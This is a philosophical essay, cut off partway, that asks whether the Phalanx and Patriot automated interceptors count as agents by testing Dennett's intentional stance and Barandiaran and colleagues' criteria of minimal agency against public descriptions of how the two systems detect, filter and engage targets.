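# Are automated interceptors agents? Philosophical criteria of minimal agency applied to Phalanx and Patriot

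## What do automated interceptors do, and what would it mean to call one an agent?

An automated interceptor is a weapon system that detects incoming missiles, aircraft, shells or drones and destroys them with little or no human action at the moment of firing. The term covers the sensors and computer as well as the gun or missile launcher. Two American systems are the usual examples. Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun on the deck of a warship, shoots at missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. Patriot, a land-based system of trucks and trailers, fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles at much longer range.

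Phalanx was a response to the sinking of the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, which Egyptian missile boats hit with Soviet-designed Styx missiles in October 1967. Navies that had prepared to fight piloted aircraft discovered that they had almost nothing to stop a small, low, fast missile. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the American arms maker General Dynamics built Phalanx by automating an army anti-aircraft gun. The first production guns went aboard the carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980.

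People who describe these machines often write that a Phalanx "decides" to engage or "considers" a target dead. Whether those verbs are literally true is a question about agency. An agent is something that acts, rather than merely undergoing events. Diving off a cliff is an action, for example, but slipping off it is not. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have tried to define minimal agency, the least a system must have to count as acting, without assuming that it is conscious or able to reason. Interceptors are an awkward case because so much happens inside the machine between the last human order and the shot.

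### One Phalanx engagement

Before any missile appears, sailors load the ammunition drum, switch the gun on and choose its mode. In automatic mode the gun fires without a further human order, though people can still halt it. In manual mode the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then shows a recommendation to fire, which an operator must order. The crew can also adjust the minimum and maximum speeds for an object to count as a target.

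The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up objects at about 10 nautical miles, or 18.5 km. From successive echoes the computer works out each object's bearing, distance, height, speed and heading, which together make up its track. Every track then has to pass the threat filter, a fixed set of tests. NavWeaps lists them as questions:

1. Is the object coming closer? The computer discards anything outbound.
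2. Could it manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed? An object need not be flying straight at the ship to pass.
3. Does its speed lie between the minimum and the maximum?

Phalanx does not test whether an object is an enemy. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge, a technique called "identification friend or foe", but Phalanx does not recognise the reply. A friendly aeroplane that approaches the ship at a suitable speed therefore passes the filter as a missile would. The filter, the reach of the gun, and the stops that keep the gun from firing into the ship together determine the engagement envelope, which is the set of objects, speeds, distances and directions at which the system is allowed and able to fire.

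The computer ranks the tracks that pass, and can process up to six at a time. Motors then swing the mount towards the first of them at up to 115 degrees a second, so a quarter turn takes less than a second. A second radar takes over when the target is about 8 km away. This tracking radar covers a much smaller patch of sky than the search radar but measures position far more precisely, which the computer needs in order to aim. The computer also has to predict the missile's path, because the gun must point at where the missile will be when the rounds arrive.

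Phalanx begins firing at about 2 km, though NavWeaps gives about two miles and *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a 2003 summary from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the range as classified. The shorter distance fits the ballistics better. A round leaves the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second. If the gun opens fire on a missile 2 km away and closing at 300 metres a second, the first round meets it after about 1.4 seconds, roughly 1.6 km from the ship, or slightly nearer with air resistance. NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres for the gun's older tungsten ammunition. Rounds fired at two miles would meet the missile well beyond that range, although newer ammunition reaches farther.

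While the gun fires, the fire-control system (the sensors, computer and drives that turn a detected object into an aimed shot) tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the gun to close it. This is called closed-loop spotting. On older ships, a human spotter did the equivalent job by watching where shells fell and calling corrections. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target, but the correction probably can't explain this. At 75 rounds a second, the third round leaves about 27 milliseconds after the first, which has by then travelled only 30 metres. If the third round does hit, the initial aim was good. The correction matters over the next second or two, when the missile may turn and the first prediction goes out of date. The gun also scatters its rounds on purpose to make up for pointing errors, according to the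 National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

The gun stops firing at a target when the radar data fit one of two patterns. In a "hard kill", the target vanishes from the radar because it has blown up or hit the sea. In a "soft kill", its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The computer then turns to the next target on the list or ceases fire. The search radar keeps searching throughout. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only close-in weapon in service that autonomously performs the whole chain, from search to kill assessment.

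People choose the mode and the speed limits, after engineers have chosen the tests an object must pass and the rules for ranking targets. The machine computes everything that depends on the particular object: its track, whether it passes the tests, its rank, when to open fire, the aim, the corrections and when to stop. In automatic mode no person picks the individual target, though people have decided in advance what kinds of object count as targets. Much of the later argument over agency depends on how much weight each of these facts should get.

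### Why seconds favour automatic mode

The case for letting the machine fire on its own rests mostly on how little time there is to respond. The table gives the time left before impact for a missile flying straight at the ship. A speed of 300 metres a second is just below the speed of sound, and 680 is about twice the speed of sound.

| Distance from the ship | What happens there | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 680 m/s |
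|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 km | Search radar detects the missile | 62 s | 27 s |
| 8 km | Tracking radar takes over | 27 s | 12 s |
| 2 km | Gun opens fire | 6.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 0.5 km | Gun loses most of its effect | 1.7 s | 0.7 s |

The last row rests on the National Research Council's judgement that the gun's effectiveness is low inside half a kilometre. At that range, only detonating the missile's warhead works. Breaking the airframe does not help much because the pieces have so little distance left to travel. The gun therefore has about five useful seconds against the slower missile.

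According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, against missiles and aircraft, from a magazine of 1,550. At that rate it could fire 500 rounds in the 6.7 seconds a target takes to cover the last 2 km to the ship, which is also the burst length that the National Research Council gives. The full magazine lasts just under 21 seconds, enough for three such bursts. Sailors then have to reload, which took between 10 and 30 minutes on the earliest version. A crew that fires at the wrong object therefore uses up limited ammunition, in addition to any damage it does.

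In manual mode, the operator has to notice the recommendation, judge it and give the order. If this takes three seconds from the moment the gun could open fire, the slower missile will have covered 900 of its last 2,000 metres, and the faster one will already have struck. Two missiles arriving a few seconds apart make this harder, because every second spent on the first leaves less time for the second. The attack may also come in the middle of the night, after months without incident.

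Aiming and spotting have to be automatic, because no one can correct a stream of 75 rounds a second by hand, but the arithmetic does not show that permission to fire must be automatic too. An operator who starts watching the track when a subsonic missile is 8 km away has about 20 seconds before it comes within range of the gun, and could approve the shot in advance. That is long enough to say yes or no to firing at one object on a quiet sea, provided that somebody is watching and the radar has found the missile in time, but too short to investigate much about what the object is.

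Crews have used manual mode because of the threat filter. Two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in 1987. Its captain told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Choosing a mode means weighing the risk of firing at a friend against the risk of firing too late. Because attacks are fast, designers have reason to provide an automatic mode, and crews have reason to use it when they expect missiles. In automatic mode, the human decision comes earlier, before anyone knows what the target will be.

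### Patriot

Patriot does a similar job with more parts and more people. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual from 2000, describes a firing battery as a radar on a trailer, a control station in a truck-mounted shelter, a power plant, radio masts and eight launchers. Each launcher holds four missiles of the older type or sixteen of the newer PAC-3. Cables and radio links join the parts, and one computer in the control station serves them all. A Phalanx mount is more compact and can work alone if it has electricity, cooling water and the ship's heading.

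The radar first searches the sky, detects objects and tracks them. The control station receives the tracks and labels each one unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a track is labelled hostile, the computer can send a launch command to a launcher. The radar then picks up the missile in flight and opens a two-way data link with it. At first the computer steers the missile from the ground towards the target's general area. When the missile's own seeker picks up radar energy reflecting off the target, the missile relays those signals to the ground, and the computer uses them to guide it the rest of the way. The Army calls this "track via missile". A proximity fuse sets off the warhead near the target. The PAC-3 missile instead has a more accurate seeker and strikes the target directly.

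Both systems run on feedback. In Phalanx, the computer corrects the gun's aim but cannot steer rounds already in the air. In Patriot, the computer corrects the missile itself, up to the last moments of its flight. The more important difference for questions of agency is that Patriot sorts objects into friendly and hostile before it or its operator fires, whereas Phalanx has no category for a friend. Patriot can therefore attach the wrong label to an object, a mistake Phalanx cannot make.

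Two separate settings determine how much of this the crew does. The computer labels tracks when identification is automatic, and an operator labels them when it is manual. Engagement can be automatic or semiautomatic. In semiautomatic mode, the computer proposes a target and an operator orders the launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches against hostile tracks unless somebody intervenes. A crew could combine manual identification with automatic engagement, or automatic identification with semiautomatic engagement. Whether the machine or the human selects the target in Patriot therefore depends on both settings.

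Three soldiers work in the control station: a tactical control officer and an assistant, who operate the system, and a communications operator. A battalion centre coordinates several such stations. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) describe the work of the officer and assistant as supervisory control, monitoring an automated process and stepping in to start, change or stop it. They asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators in interviews to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most damaging, with a mean of 6.9 on a scale where 8 was worst. Automation bias, the habit of accepting the system's recommendations uncritically, ranked near the bottom with a mean of 3.0, although the soldiers with the most technical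 training seemed to worry about it more.

These are opinions from a small group, not measurements of what crews do under attack, but they complicate the idea that having a person at the console makes the decision a human one. An operator who orders a launch based on a label the computer assigned, without knowing how it arrived at that label, has contributed rather little to the choice of target. The mode setting alone therefore cannot show where the action comes from. If the machine is an agent in automatic mode, it does not obviously stop being one when an operator confirms what it proposes.

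### Why the word "agent" is in dispute

Phalanx and Patriot are both agents under one widely taught definition, whether they run in manual or automatic mode. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. Phalanx has two radars as sensors and a motorised gun as an effector, while Patriot has a radar and missiles.

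The definition also covers much simpler devices. A thermostat senses temperature and switches a boiler, a supermarket door senses a customer and opens, and a land mine senses pressure and explodes. This breadth does no harm in a textbook on building programs, whose readers want one vocabulary for everything from a thermostat to a robot. But it doesn't help someone who wonders whether a Phalanx acts in a way that a land mine does not, because the definition counts both as agents. The phrase "can be viewed as" is a further problem because it makes agency depend on whether an observer can take a certain view, and with some effort an observer can take that view of almost anything.

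Other definitions from the same decade are stricter. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects several of them. For Pattie Maes, an agent is a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex and changing environment. Randall Beer allows the goals to be either internal or external, which would include an interceptor whose goals come from the Navy. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda" and to act so as to affect what it senses in the future. Phalanx meets the second requirement almost exactly, since its closed-loop spotting consists of firing, sensing where the rounds go and firing again. But the definition doesn't settle whether Phalanx has its own agenda, which is the original question.

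Barandiaran and colleagues object that most such definitions use words as obscure as "agent" itself. If an agent is whatever performs actions, and an action is whatever an agent does, no amount of radar data will show whether a Phalanx is an agent. Words like "goal" and "perception" raise the same problem. A useful test has to specify what to look for in the system or its behaviour without assuming agency. Two well-known proposals are meant to do this, and they rely on different kinds of evidence.

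The first comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and is based on prediction. One way to predict a machine is to take the design stance, which means assuming that it works as its designers intended. On this approach, a Phalanx will fire because an inbound track has passed three tests and come within range. Another way is to take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. The Phalanx will then fire because it believes that a missile is coming and wants to protect the ship. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense he thinks worth having, if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of cases. Applying this test to an interceptor means asking whether attributing beliefs to it adds anything useful to a three-line description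 of its filter.

The second proposal, Barandiaran and colleagues' own, concerns how a system is organised. They expect nobody to dispute that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and they draw three conditions from this description. Individuality requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, so that the boundary does not depend on an observer's convenience. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to modulate its interaction with the environment more than the environment does. Normativity requires the system to regulate that interaction by norms it generates itself, so that it can fail by its own standard and not only by somebody else's. They claim that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for minimal agency.

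They illustrate the conditions with five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does it generate the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, membrane included | No: the flow is a physical process that the cell does not direct | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
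| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body maintains itself | Yes: the movement comes from the body | No: the movement answers to no norm of the person's | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes: it is a living organism | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: warmth keeps the kitten within the limits it needs to live | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes: it produces and maintains itself | Yes: the movement comes from the bacterium | Yes: the movement serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

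A tremor comes from the person, but nobody would call it something the person does, so being the source of a movement is not enough for agency. It is also not enough for an interaction to satisfy a norm set by the system's own body, since warmth is good for a kitten by that standard even when its mother does the warming. Both verdicts match ordinary usage, which is the kind of support Barandiaran and colleagues claim for them. The conditions require little in the way of mind, since a bacterium meets them without a nervous system, let alone beliefs.

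The table is less helpful on individuality. The gas fails all three conditions, so it cannot show what the lack of individuality alone would do. No case has asymmetry or normativity without individuality, because Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition: the other two make little sense without an individual to have them. If a Phalanx is not an individual, then strictly there is no system of the right kind to test for the other two, however active the gun may look. One can still test for them provisionally by treating the mount as if it were an individual. This is worth doing because a machine that failed only one condition would be a different thing from one that failed all three.

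The claim that the three conditions are sufficient for agency is also weaker than the claim that they are necessary. Arguments and cases support necessity, but for sufficiency Barandiaran and colleagues report only that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three conditions and is not an agent, which does not rule such a system out. They also describe the whole definition as a proposal that later evidence may force them to revise. For an interceptor such as Phalanx, sufficiency matters only if it meets all three conditions, because if it fails any one, necessity alone is enough to exclude it.

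None of the five cases is a machine, so the table doesn't give an answer for Phalanx or Patriot. The two tests can also disagree. Dennett's depends on how well a description predicts behaviour, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that behaviour alone is a much weaker basis for judging agency than a study of the mechanism. A gun that behaved exactly like a creature defending its home might pass Dennett's test and still, on their account, be no more of an agent than the gas.

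## Does treating an interceptor as a believer help to predict it?

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) defends the claim that being a believer is nothing more than being "reliably and voluminously" predictable as a rational agent, which many philosophers find too generous. Because this test is about prediction, anyone with a list of radar contacts can try it on a Phalanx by hand.

Besides the design stance and the intentional stance, Dennett describes a physical stance, which means predicting a thing's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of nature. In his example of an alarm clock, almost anyone can use the design stance to tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if the clock were filled with liquid helium, predicting its behavior would require the physical stance.

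Predicting a Phalanx from the physical stance would mean calculating the currents in the motors that turn its mount. The design stance predicts from the threat filter instead, and the intentional stance from what a sensible defender of the ship would do. Each step saves work but adds a risk. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine has broken down, and an intentional-stance prediction also fails if the machine works perfectly but follows a rule that serves its purpose badly. In an early passage quoted by Stich (2011) in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Dennett accepts that the predictor assumes "the rationality of the design or programming" as well as the absence of malfunction.

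Dennett gives a recipe for working out what a system believes and wants:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Give it the beliefs it ought to have. These are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
3. Give it the desires it ought to have. For people these start with survival, food and comfort, and extend to whatever they believe will bring those about.
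4. Predict that it will do what furthers its desires, if its beliefs are true.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and weakens that assumption where the facts require it. The predictor can attribute false beliefs to the system, but must explain how each one arose from true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, correctly, that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar.

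The method is easy to apply to a Phalanx. Its purpose is to keep anything from hitting the ship, so we treat that as its desire. Its beliefs come from its radars, so they cover each object's track but not whose side an aircraft is on. We therefore predict that the gun will shoot at whatever is about to hit the ship and nothing else.

Treating an interceptor as a believer helps to predict it only if reasoning from its supposed beliefs and desires yields predictions we could not have made anyway. Dennett illustrates the problem with the lectern he is speaking from. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. We would predict that a rational lectern would stay put, and it does. If that made the lectern an intentional system, everything else would be one too. Dennett answers that the exercise gives us no new predictive power, because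 we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

### Four radar contacts

Suppose a Phalanx is in automatic mode and the crew has set a minimum target speed of 100 metres a second and a maximum of 1,000. These limits and the four contacts in the table are invented. All four contacts come within range of the gun.

| Contact | Prediction from "it wants to protect the ship" | Prediction from the threat filter |
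|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at the ship at 300 m/s | Fires | Fires |
| Aircraft flying away at 250 m/s | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Explosive drone flying at the ship at 50 m/s | Fires | Holds fire, because the drone is below the minimum speed |
| Friendly aircraft approaching at 200 m/s | Holds fire | Fires, because the aircraft passes all three tests |

The third row applies to the radar filter alone. Newer Phalanx guns also carry an infrared camera that helps crews deal with slow aircraft.

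If the machine is working, predictions based on the filter are right in all four rows, while those based on the goal are right in only two. The goal-based predictions go wrong where a prediction would be most useful, since most people already expect an anti-missile gun to shoot at missiles.

A defender of the intentional stance can correct the prediction in the third row by adding a belief, perhaps that slow objects are harmless. But nobody could have known to add that belief without first looking up the minimum speed, so, as with the lectern, it predicts nothing we didn't already know. The belief also lacks the kind of history that Dennett requires of a false one, because a sailor entered the minimum speed and the gun did not infer the belief from anything it had observed.

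The difference grows if the attack continues. A human defender who watched one slow drone hit the ship would shoot at the next, but a Phalanx with unchanged settings would not fire at the second slow drone or any after it.

The friendly aircraft is a harder case. The gun has no information about whose aircraft it is, so Dennett's recipe has us attribute ignorance to it rather than a false belief. A rational defender who saw an unidentified aircraft approaching fast would probably wait if it were peacetime off a busy coast, but would probably shoot in the middle of a missile attack. The filter gives the same result in peace and in war. Reasoning from the goal therefore gives different predictions depending on circumstances that have no effect on the machine. Real misfires have messier causes than this row, but the row is enough to show that the goal and the filter don't describe the same behaviour.

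### What a visitor can predict

So far the comparison has assumed an observer who knows the settings. A visitor on the bridge might know only that the white-domed machine on deck defends the ship against missiles. That visitor can still predict that the gun will turn and fire when a missile appears, and that it will leave a departing airliner alone.

The visitor does better than someone who always predicts that the gun will do nothing, because the visitor can say when it will act. The percentage of correct predictions is the wrong measure of this success, since in a quiet month "the gun will do nothing" is right almost every time, and we made the same prediction about the lectern.

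Somebody who does not know the gun's ranking rule can still make a fairly detailed prediction. If six missiles approach at once, the gun could take them in 720 different orders. An observer can reasonably guess that it will start with the missile due to arrive first. The guess could be wrong, but it rules out five-sixths of the possible orders.

Asking what the gun wants helps the visitor a good deal, but it doesn't help a technician who has the filter and the ranking rule. John McCarthy, a computer scientist who helped to found artificial intelligence, accepted this sort of result in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considered it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody to understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascription is most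 straightforward for simple machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

McCarthy also gave reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when one has its complete listing, and some of them apply to a Phalanx. A technician who has read every line of the program still cannot observe the computer's state at a given moment. If the mount turns towards an empty patch of sky, "it thinks there's something there" is a quick and accurate way of saying that the computer holds a track that matches no real object. McCarthy noticed that people often find faults this way, first diagnosing a false belief and then looking for the mechanism that produced it. His point that simulating a program may be a billion times too slow does not apply to the filter, because anyone can work through it by hand.

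"The Phalanx believes that a missile is coming" does less well by the standard of legitimacy, because it carries only some of the information that the same statement would carry about a sailor, and most is missing. If a sailor believes that a missile is coming, we can expect the sailor to shout a warning, take cover, answer questions about the missile and feel relieved if it turns out to be a gull. We can expect the gun only to turn on its mount and probably fire.

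The contrast between visitor and technician is more awkward for Dennett, who thinks it would be intolerable if a thing were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Yet his answer about the lectern appeals to what the predictor already knew, and the technician already knows more than the visitor. To keep both claims, he needs something in the behaviour itself that even a better-informed observer would miss without the intentional stance.

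### Martians, sea creatures and the same missile twice

Dennett considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would no more need to think of us as believers than an engineer needs to think of a thermostat as one. Would we fail to be believers from their point of view?

Dennett replies that the Martians would predict everything and still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can calculate how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone dial. But they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

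He then imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after they overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. The human can ignore the details of the journey because Mr Gardner will deal with whatever happens on the way.

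The motor currents in a Phalanx are different in every engagement, because the ship rolls, the wind blows and the missile weaves. The rounds still move towards the target, because closed-loop spotting corrects the aim. A Martian who calculated every current without noticing this would also miss a real pattern in part of what the Phalanx does.

Dennett says, however, that the patterns in human behaviour can be described only from the intentional stance. An engineer can describe the Phalanx's pattern from the design stance, as feedback that keeps reducing the aiming error. The pattern is also confined to aiming. A Phalanx has no second way of stopping the missile if its mount jams, whereas Mr Gardner can take another road if his is closed, or telephone to say that dinner will be late.

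Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), thinks Dennett should turn this kind of reasoning into a rule. Under Bennett's "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The visitor on the bridge has only a weaker excuse for talking this way, namely ignorance of the mechanism.

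Bennett imagines an animal that lives in water. Suppose that whenever it detects a certain chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention what the animal thinks or wants. Suppose instead that many different signs set the animal moving, and that it moves in many different ways. The situations have in common only that the animal could do something to get food, or that they closely resemble situations in which it could, and the movements only that they would be likely to bring it food. Then we cannot group the situations or the movements without mentioning food, and this entitles us to say that the animal wants it.

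For a Phalanx, the condition has to be checked for both inputs and outputs. The inputs give some support for treating the gun as a believer. A high, diving missile and one skimming the waves produce very different radar echoes, and what they share is roughly that each missile could hit the ship. But the gun only calculates this from position, heading and speed. Anyone who has the formula can pick out the same objects without any notion of protection. They will also pick out a friendly aircraft that fits it, which a notion of protection would exclude.

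The output side is clearer, since the gun's only response is to turn and fire. It cannot put out decoys, ask the captain to change course or warn the ship alongside. A warship with its whole crew does all of these things, and it is hard to say what they have in common without saying that somebody is trying to keep missiles away from the ship. The warship would come much closer than the gun to meeting Bennett's condition.

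Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that the condition does not draw as firm a line as Bennett hopes. One theorist will see a unifying concept where another sees shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic responses joined by "or". Dennett adds that nothing, people included, tracks reasons perfectly. There are only better and worse approximations, as with real bearings and a frictionless one.

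This reply is strong for animals, because nobody has the full list of an animal's automatic responses, and we can always wonder whether a longer list would explain the behaviour as well as the concept does. The reply is much weaker for a Phalanx, because the list is short and its engineers wrote it down. Whichever of them is right about the sea creature, we don't need to talk about what the gun wants to see how its behaviour fits together.

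The visitor did predict the gun's behaviour without any list, most likely by relying on the people who built it. They wanted to protect ships and were competent, so the gun probably does roughly what a defender would. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two ways of understanding the design stance towards technical artefacts, only one of which involves taking the intentional stance towards a designer. The visitor's reasoning fits that one, because it attributes beliefs and desires to engineers at General Dynamics rather than to the gun.

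McCarthy went further in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), notes written before Dennett's essay appeared in print. He suggested that the intentional stance is an example of the design stance, because intentional systems have to be the way they are to achieve their goals with the information and computing power they have. On that view, the two stances should give the same predictions about well-designed behaviour. Their predictions differ for the drone and the friendly aircraft because the gun's design does not fully match the goal.

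### Could the same states be about something else?

The predictive test does not depend on a system's internal mechanism. As Stich points out, Dennett would attribute the same beliefs to two robots that behave alike but run quite different programs. Starting from the example of a thermostat, Dennett argues that the test is stricter than this suggests, because a system needs complex internal workings to behave in rich and versatile ways.

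Even attributing about half a dozen beliefs to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. The mechanism itself contains only something like "the A is too F, so do K", where the letters stand for whatever it is attached to. We say that its state is about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler.

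A more elaborate thermostat might have eyes that can spot shivering people, ears so that somebody can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold. It might also buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Eventually we cannot think of anywhere else it would work, and at that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

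In a note to the essay, Dennett credits McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking. A very short coded message can be deciphered in several unrelated ways, while a long one usually has a single solution. A thermostat's states are like a very short message.

Engineers have, in effect, carried out this experiment on Phalanx. When insurgents in Iraq began firing mortars and rockets at American bases, the Army put the naval gun, with little redesign, on a trailer with its own generator. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005), the original gun had proved able to hit 155 mm artillery shells, and programmers modified the software to detect smaller objects, such as 82 mm mortar shells. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)* dates the official requirement to September 2004 and reports that the whole system was in the field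 eight months later.

On land, other radars detect the shells first, and a separate fire-control system predicts where each shell is going and passes the information to the gun (Defense Industry Daily, *Phalanx CIWS*). The Pentagon's 2006 test report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, lists intercepting fire without hitting friendly aircraft as one of the system's purposes, using a shared picture of what is in the air and on the ground. The gun now fires rounds that self-destruct if they miss, because they would otherwise land on a city instead of in the sea.

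The other transplant, SeaRAM, stays on a ship. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ship systems, describes it as the Phalanx mount and fire-control system with a missile launcher in place of the gun. It keeps the radar, the camera and the "inherent threat evaluation" of Phalanx and carries 11 missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021). However, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in 2016 that SeaRAM uses a modified version of the Phalanx decision system and an extra sensor for electronic signals. More recently, the Navy has used Phalanx as a platform for laser weapons, according to Kunstmann (2025) in *Close-in Weapons Systems*.

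When an object has passed every test, the computer on a ship is in a state that we would call the gun's belief that a missile is about to hit the ship. On the trailer, much the same state occurs in much the same machine when a mortar shell is about to hit a base. So the state isn't specifically about missiles or ships, and can at most be about something like "a fast object approaching the place where I am". In SeaRAM, the state that used to start a gun now launches a missile, so its content wasn't "time to use the gun" either.

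Phalanx is tied to its work more closely than a thermostat is, so the transplants do not show that its state could be about anything. The thermostat's controller moved between unrelated jobs, such as regulating a water tank. Every version of Phalanx still shoots down things flying towards it, and it needed new software even to move between these similar jobs.

A naval gunner can also be posted from a destroyer to Baghdad, to defend a new place against a new kind of shell, and nobody concludes that the gunner's beliefs were empty all along. The gunner notices the move, stops believing that there is a ship to defend, and starts worrying about where stray rounds will land. Dennett requires this kind of response. He says that a richer system put in a changed environment will in effect notice the change and adjust its own state to suit. When Phalanx was moved, other people noticed what was different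 and made the adjustments. Programmers changed what it could detect, and somebody else thought about the houses and changed the ammunition.

### How much of a believer is it?

Dennett would allow us to call a Phalanx an intentional system. He thinks that as a thermostat gains abilities, no single "magic moment" turns it into something that represents its surroundings, and he is happy to talk about the beliefs of clams. He treats the difference as one of degree, and a Phalanx ranks low on his own tests. The gun keeps up-to-date information about several objects at once and corrects its aim as it fires, which a thermostat cannot do. But it has more states of the same kind, with few additional ways to use them. Its information about an object supports conclusions only about whether, when and where to shoot.

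In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy compares calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 as a number. These numbers are not very interesting, but it would be odd to exclude them just to impress people who doubt that numbers are useful. By this analogy, Phalanx might be a slightly more interesting case than a thermostat, though still a simple one.

McCarthy also doubted that we must always ascribe goals to a system to ascribe beliefs to it, and thought that much more partial structures would often be reasonable. A partial structure suits Phalanx better than the full recipe does. The belief-like description "It has the missile 4 km out on the port side" lets us predict where the gun will point, even when the track is false and the gun points at nothing. The ascription that failed in the table was the goal, "It wants to protect the ship."

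Treating Patriot as a believer helps slightly more than treating Phalanx as one. With automatic identification, Patriot could hold its fire against the friendly aircraft in the table's last row, as a defender would, if its computer had labelled the track correctly. The crew can also act on the statement "Patriot thinks that aircraft is hostile", since the label may be wrong and they may have time to override it. Adding that Patriot wants to defend the city would not help them decide.

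## Is an interceptor an individual in its own right?

Individuality seems the easiest of the three conditions for a Phalanx to meet. The mount weighs just over six tonnes, stands on the deck as one unit, and carries its own radars, computer, gun and ammunition, so its physical boundary is clear. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a typology of AI agents, defines individuality only as existing as an entity separate from the environment, and leaves it out of its own four conditions. A Phalanx meets this definition, but so do inert objects such as an anchor.

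Barandiaran and colleagues want a boundary that the system draws by its own activity, and they support this demand with an argument about observers.

### The regress argument

People can treat almost any collection of things as a unit. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to count them together. A clock is more cohesive because its parts are physically linked, but the links do not settle what belongs to it. The winding key is part of the clock if we care about keeping it going, but not if we only want to know the time. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people call robots agents for these same two reasons: their parts hold together, and the whole does something that a designer or observer finds useful.

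Suppose a Phalanx is one thing only because an observer draws a line around it. The observer must also be one thing, or there would be nobody to draw the line. If a second observer has to draw a line around the first, the second needs a third, and so on without end. The series ends only if some system draws its own boundary. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, thought that organisms do this. In his view, an organism's identity is its own, whereas "to the artifact the identity is accorded".

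The regress shows that at least one thing must be an individual in its own right, but not that every agent must be. For a Phalanx, the regress ends with the engineers who drew its boundary, because they are organisms and so individuals in their own right. Denying that the Phalanx is an agent therefore requires a further premise, that an agent cannot get its boundary from another agent.

The best support for that premise is the idea that an agent does something by itself. If we decide where the system ends, we also decide which events are its own doing. A Phalanx takes the ship's heading from a compass elsewhere on board. Suppose an error in the compass makes the gun point the wrong way. The system has made a mistake if we count the compass as part of it, but has received bad information if we don't. The wiring gives us no reason to prefer either description.

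### A network that keeps itself going

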